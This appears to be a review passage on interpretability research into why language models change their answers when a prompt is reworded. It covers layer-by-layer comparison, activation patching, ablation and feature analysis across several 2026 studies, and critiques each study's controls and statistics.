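Steering can correct an answer without showing what made it wrong. A more direct approach is to compare the model's runs layer by layer on two wordings of the same question, one it answers correctly and one it doesn't, to find the component that turns the difference in wording into a wrong answer.

### Arithmetic problems with new names and number formats

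In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of original and reworded problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 pairs and the number format in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the reworded version.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
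| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, new number formats | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Average layer of first divergence, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Average layer of first divergence, stable pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Answers that patching restored | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Flips corrected by the best repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

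Changing number formats hurt performance more than changing names in all three models, but some of that effect could be a scoring error. The models were prompted to put the answer after a marker, and a model given a problem stated in "dollars" might write "18 dollars" there instead of "18". The paper's description of its scoring doesn't rule this out.

Han and colleagues used the logit lens to find the first layer at which two runs diverge, meaning that their top-ranked tokens differ. Flipped pairs, whose answers changed with the wording, diverged about two layers earlier than stable pairs, whose answers didn't. This gap is too small to identify a flip. If one flipped pair and one stable pair are picked at random, the flipped pair diverges at an earlier layer about 58% of the time in Mistral, 54% in Llama and 61% in Qwen, compared with 50% by chance. Stable pairs diverge too, so a difference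 in the top token often doesn't change the answer.

Han and colleagues also measured how often the gap between the two lens readings widened from one layer to the next. After the first divergence, the gap widened at 62% of layers in Mistral's flipped pairs and 55% in its stable ones. In Qwen, the figures were 50% and 47%, so the gap narrowed about as often as it widened. These results give only weak support to the idea that the effects of small wording differences grow steadily with depth.

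### What patching and zeroing located

Patching seemed to separate the models more clearly. For 60 flipped problems per model, Han and colleagues reran the reworded prompt and, one layer at a time, replaced the vectors at the differing tokens with those from the original run. This restored most of Llama's answers but almost none of Mistral's or Qwen's. They call Llama's failures localised and conclude that the other two models' failures are spread over many places.

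Qwen's score of zero is odd. If two prompts differ only in a name, and both names have the same number of tokens, restoring the original vectors before the first layer recreates the original prompt. The right answer must then return. Restoring them after one of the first few layers should work nearly as well, even if the fault later involves the whole network. A mismatch between the tokens of the two prompts would explain the zero at least as well as a distributed fault.

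In a second test, Han and colleagues set the output of one layer's attention or MLP to zero and checked whether this restored the right answer. In Mistral, removing attention at some layer corrected 27 of 60 answers and removing an MLP corrected 21. In Qwen the numbers were 24 and 29. Han and colleagues therefore attribute Mistral's failures mainly to attention and Qwen's mainly to MLP layers, but gaps of six and five cases could easily be due to chance. Trying many layers also gives each problem many chances to succeed by luck. If zeroing any one layer had a 2% chance of producing the right answer, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed in 48% of cases, close to Mistral's 45% for attention.

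In Llama, removing an MLP by zeroing its output corrected 46 answers, slightly more than patching did. Zeroing restores no information from the original prompt, so Llama's wrong answers on these problems may simply be easy to change. If so, the success of patching is weaker evidence of where the fault was.

*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) includes a control in which translated maths problems were adapted to Arab countries by changing names, places, currencies and numerals. For example, Lloyd's egg farm in Toulouse became Metwally's in Cairo. Across three Gemma 4 models, correctness differed between the translated and adapted versions in 8.8% of 3,582 pairs. Roughly 180 answers went from right to wrong and 135 from wrong to right, so average accuracy hardly changed. The share of pairs that differed fell from 12.9% in the smallest model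 to 5.6% in the largest. Some answers would have changed anyway. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and dialect, sampling new answers to the same prompt changed correctness at least as often as adapting the problem did.

For the pairs whose answers changed, Abo Mokh and colleagues copied the vectors at the changed words from one version into the other. At the best layer, 54.7% of answers were then correct, versus 35.7% when they patched unrelated words. But using vectors from the changed words of a different problem gave 52.3%, so the positions of the changed words evidently matter, while restoring the particular name or number adds little. Han and colleagues did not run this control, so part of the recovery they found in Llama could also have occurred with vectors from a different problem.

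Their repairs mostly failed. One method added the average difference between original and reworded activations, and another retrained a few layers. Han and colleagues point out that Llama's failures, which had looked the most localised, were also the easiest to repair. Even in Llama, adding the average difference corrected only 12.2% of flips, whereas patching with vectors from the same problem had restored 72% of the answers in the smaller sample. A third method edited Qwen's MLP weights directly and left slightly more answers wrong than before.

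### Prompts of different length

Patching, like the split between weights and values, requires pairing the tokens of two prompts, which is difficult when their lengths differ. If a new name takes two tokens instead of one, every later token shifts by one position. Pairing tokens by position would then copy one word's vector into its neighbour's place. Han and colleagues don't say how they handled prompts of different lengths. Their three models also split text into tokens differently, so the same two prompts could line up in one model but not in another.

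*What's in a Name?* (2026), which tests how models use the form of drug names, keeps only prompts of equal length, leaving 168 sets. Few natural paraphrases would pass this filter, and those that did would mostly be single-word swaps.

Another solution is to match landmarks. The prompts in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) have fixed headings such as "TASK" and "CONSTRAINT". The method pairs these headings across two prompts, then matches the tokens between them by relative position. If a section runs from token 10 to 14 in one prompt and from 20 to 28 in the other, token 12 is paired with token 24. This keeps the sections aligned, but paired tokens within a section may differ in meaning. The method also doesn't work on a free paraphrase, which has no headings to match.

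Patching only the last token avoids the problem, because every prompt has one, but it misses information that later layers have yet to collect from other positions. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) shows that this omission can be large. Its experiments put a trained sequence of vectors in front of a logic problem, which changes the model's verdict and shifts every token's position by a known amount. In 24 cases on a Gemma model, restoring all the prompt's tokens at one layer undid 79% of the change. Restoring only the last token undid 1%, and restoring only the logic problem's tokens undid almost none. The same layer can therefore look decisive or irrelevant, depending on which positions the researcher patches.

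### Features that respond to an added word

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference in individual features. They added one word to the end of 900 questions from three benchmarks. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or one of three grades of insult. When models were limited to one-token answers, a random word lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 24% to 16% and GPT-5-nano's from 65% to 60%. Random words lowered accuracy more than mild insults did in six of the seven models.

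Most of these effects shrank or disappeared when the models could answer freely. Strong profanity lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 12 percentage points with one-token answers and by 2 points with free-form answers. Much of the damage may therefore be to how the reply begins, which is closer to a formatting problem than to a loss of knowledge.

Shimgekar and colleagues built attribution graphs for three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to see what changed inside them. Each node is a feature in an MLP layer. For each node, they recorded its activation, which is how strongly the feature responds to the prompt, and its influence, which is an estimate, traced through the graph's connections, of how much the feature contributes to the logits of the most likely next tokens. For each question, they then measured how much each node's activation varied with the added words. They call the quarter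 of nodes that varied least "core nodes" and the quarter that varied most "variant nodes".

On the ARC-Easy science questions, adding strong profanity to the prompts raised the average influence of variant nodes from 0.86 to 1.46 and lowered that of core nodes from 3.40 to 2.58. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that added words shift computation from stable pathways to sensitive ones.

They picked the variant nodes for their varying activation, which guarantees part of this result. They did not use influence to pick nodes, so it is a fairer test, and it differed less between groups. On average, influence changed by 49% in variant nodes, 45% in randomly chosen nodes and 40% in core nodes. Many of the most active features also only detect the added word. One responds to "please", "pls" and "kindly", and would be active whether or not the word did any harm.

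The explanation also fails on one of the benchmarks, MMLU. Random words lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 32% to 20% and Llama-3.2-1B's from 11% to 7%, but the average influence of variant nodes fell by 19% instead of rising, and the drop wasn't statistically significant. Shimgekar and colleagues didn't switch off any nodes to see whether the right answers returned. Their graphs also leave out changes in where the heads attended.

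### A misleading feature in GPT-2

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, show that a feature that seems to explain a model's failure may not cause it. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences in which one person gives an object to another, using eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" (93.3%) but on only 7.5% of the others. Changing the object changed accuracy by almost 86 percentage points, even though the object doesn't affect who receives it.

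The scoring may overstate the confusion, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as correct only if its first word was the right name. A continuation such as "gave the keys to the" would count as wrong even if the model still preferred Mary to John.

They compared 24,576 features at layer 8 between failed and successful runs. The most distinctive one was 56 times as active on failures, and its automatically generated label refers to cryptographic keys. It would be easy to conclude that GPT-2 took the keys for the cryptographic kind and lost track of the names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered this reading and then tested it in three ways:

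- They removed the feature from every position in the 45 sentences about keys. The number of correct answers went from three to two.
- They predicted failures from the raw vectors at layer 8. This worked as well as using the 100 most distinctive features, so the features made the signal easier to name but added no predictive power.
- They repeated the analysis on four new random samples of sentences. The model still failed on at least 75% of the sentences about keys, but a different feature came out on top each time.

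The evidence that the phrase has an effect is therefore strong, but the proposed cause remains uncertain. The fault could lie in an earlier layer or in several features together, and removing one feature at layer 8 wouldn't reveal either.

### A partial cause in a medical model

A feature in MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, partly passed a similar test. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, collected 158 pairs of equivalent questions about chest X-rays to which the model gave opposite answers. In their main example, the logit for "yes" was 8.75 higher than the logit for "no" when the question was "Is there pleural effusion?" but 0.625 lower when it was "Is pleural fluid present?" Feature 3818 at layer 17 was 0 for the first question and 268 for the second.

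Sadanandan and Behzadan subtracted this change from the reworded run, and the margin rose to 2.0, which restored the "yes". This recovered 2.625 of the 9.375 gap, or 28%. Doing the same with ten control features recovered 8% on average. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they chose controls that had hardly changed between the two wordings. Subtracting such small changes should have almost no effect, so even the 8% is puzzling. A random change of the same size as the real one would have been a better control.

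A later version of *PSF-Med* extends the test to all 158 cases. Removing the feature's change recovered 45% of the margin on average and fully reversed 23 flips. Setting the feature to zero for every question lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Doing the same to random features had no effect. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to flips. Other features contribute too, since each of the five that changed most could lower the flip rate by 18% to 31% in relative terms.

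It is less clear what the feature represents. *PSF-Med* describes it as responding to formal language and reports activations of at most 50 for the casual "Does this show X?" In the earlier paper, the same kind of question produced an activation of 296, and the formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" produced zero. Sadanandan and Behzadan concluded in that paper that the feature distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. Yet both questions in their main example ask about presence, and the feature was inactive for one of them.

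### Locations and causal evidence

The table lists where each group found a difference and whether changing that part of the network changed the answer.

| Study | Change to the prompt | Where the difference appeared | Causal evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Han and colleagues | Names, number formats | Single layers in Llama; many places in Mistral and Qwen | Some, but without controls for unspecific recovery |
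| Abo Mokh and colleagues | Names, places, currencies, numerals | Vectors at the changed words | Yes for the positions, little for their specific content |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | One added word | Features in MLP layers, mostly middle to late | None |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | One object | Many features at layer 8 | Tested for the top feature, with a negative result |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Paraphrased question | One feature at layer 17, among others | Yes, for part of the margin |

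None of these researchers changed only the attention weights, so we can't tell from the table how often redirected attention is the cause. Han and colleagues removed whole attention outputs, which removes the copied values along with the weights. *PSF-Med* provides only correlational evidence from attention weights. In 200 X-rays on which radiologists had marked the abnormality, the marked area received 8.4% of the attention when the answer flipped and 14.2% when it didn't.

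### Why the layer of divergence can mislead

The fault often arises in an earlier layer than the one where the two predictions diverge. Suppose layer 5 writes a number f into the residual stream, in a direction that the logit lens doesn't pick up. Under the original wording f is 1, and under the new one it is 0.4. Layer 20 reads f and adds 3f − 1.5 to the margin between the right and the wrong answer, which until then is zero in both runs. The margin becomes 1.5 under the original wording and −0.3 under the new one. The lens shows the runs diverging at layer 20, although layer 20 applies the same formula in both and the difference in f came from layer 5.

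A repair can also be made after layer 5. Adding 0.2 to f anywhere between layers 5 and 20 raises the final margin from −0.3 to 0.3, and so does adding 0.6 to the margin itself at layer 25.

A counting task shows a similar situation in a real model. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tests Llama-3.2-3B on five phrasings of an instruction to count a repeated word that occurs ten times. The model answered 14 with the original phrasing and 10 with a "how many" phrasing. In both cases the lens read "10" just before layer 26, where the wrong answer emerged under the original phrasing. The vectors entering that layer must have differed in some way that the top-ranked digit didn't show, so the trigger lay earlier in the network.

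The result also depends on the measure. Han and colleagues recorded any change in the top-ranked token, which in flipped pairs came, on average, between about 30% and 60% of the way up the network. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compares only the correct answer with the wrong one that the model gave after a paraphrase. In its examples, the preference for the wrong answer emerged in the late layers. *Hallucination-R1* treats this as a diagnostic sign, not proof of the mechanism.

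The effect of patching depends on which token is patched as well as which layer. In *What's in a Name?*, patching the medical model Meditron3 had the largest effect at layer 4 for the last token of the drug name and at layer 25 for the last token of the prompt. Both effects could be part of one process, in which the model processes the name in early layers and uses the result in late ones. A researcher who patched only the last token of the prompt would place the effect about twenty layers later than one who patched the name.

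Repairs can work at yet another depth. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) compares four models' runs on questions with and without added context about time. Copying activations from one run to the other changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases at each model's best layer. Adding an average correction instead worked well in early layers, where copying had almost no effect.

Sadanandan and Behzadan found the same kind of mismatch when they trained small additions to MedGemma's weights to make its answers more consistent. They first trained layers 15 to 19, around the feature they had found, which reduced the average difference in margin between paraphrases by 80%. Training layers 0 to 10 instead reduced it by 86%, and training layers 25 to 33 by 63%. The early layers' better result doesn't mean that the fault began there, because any change in those layers can alter what layer 17 receives.
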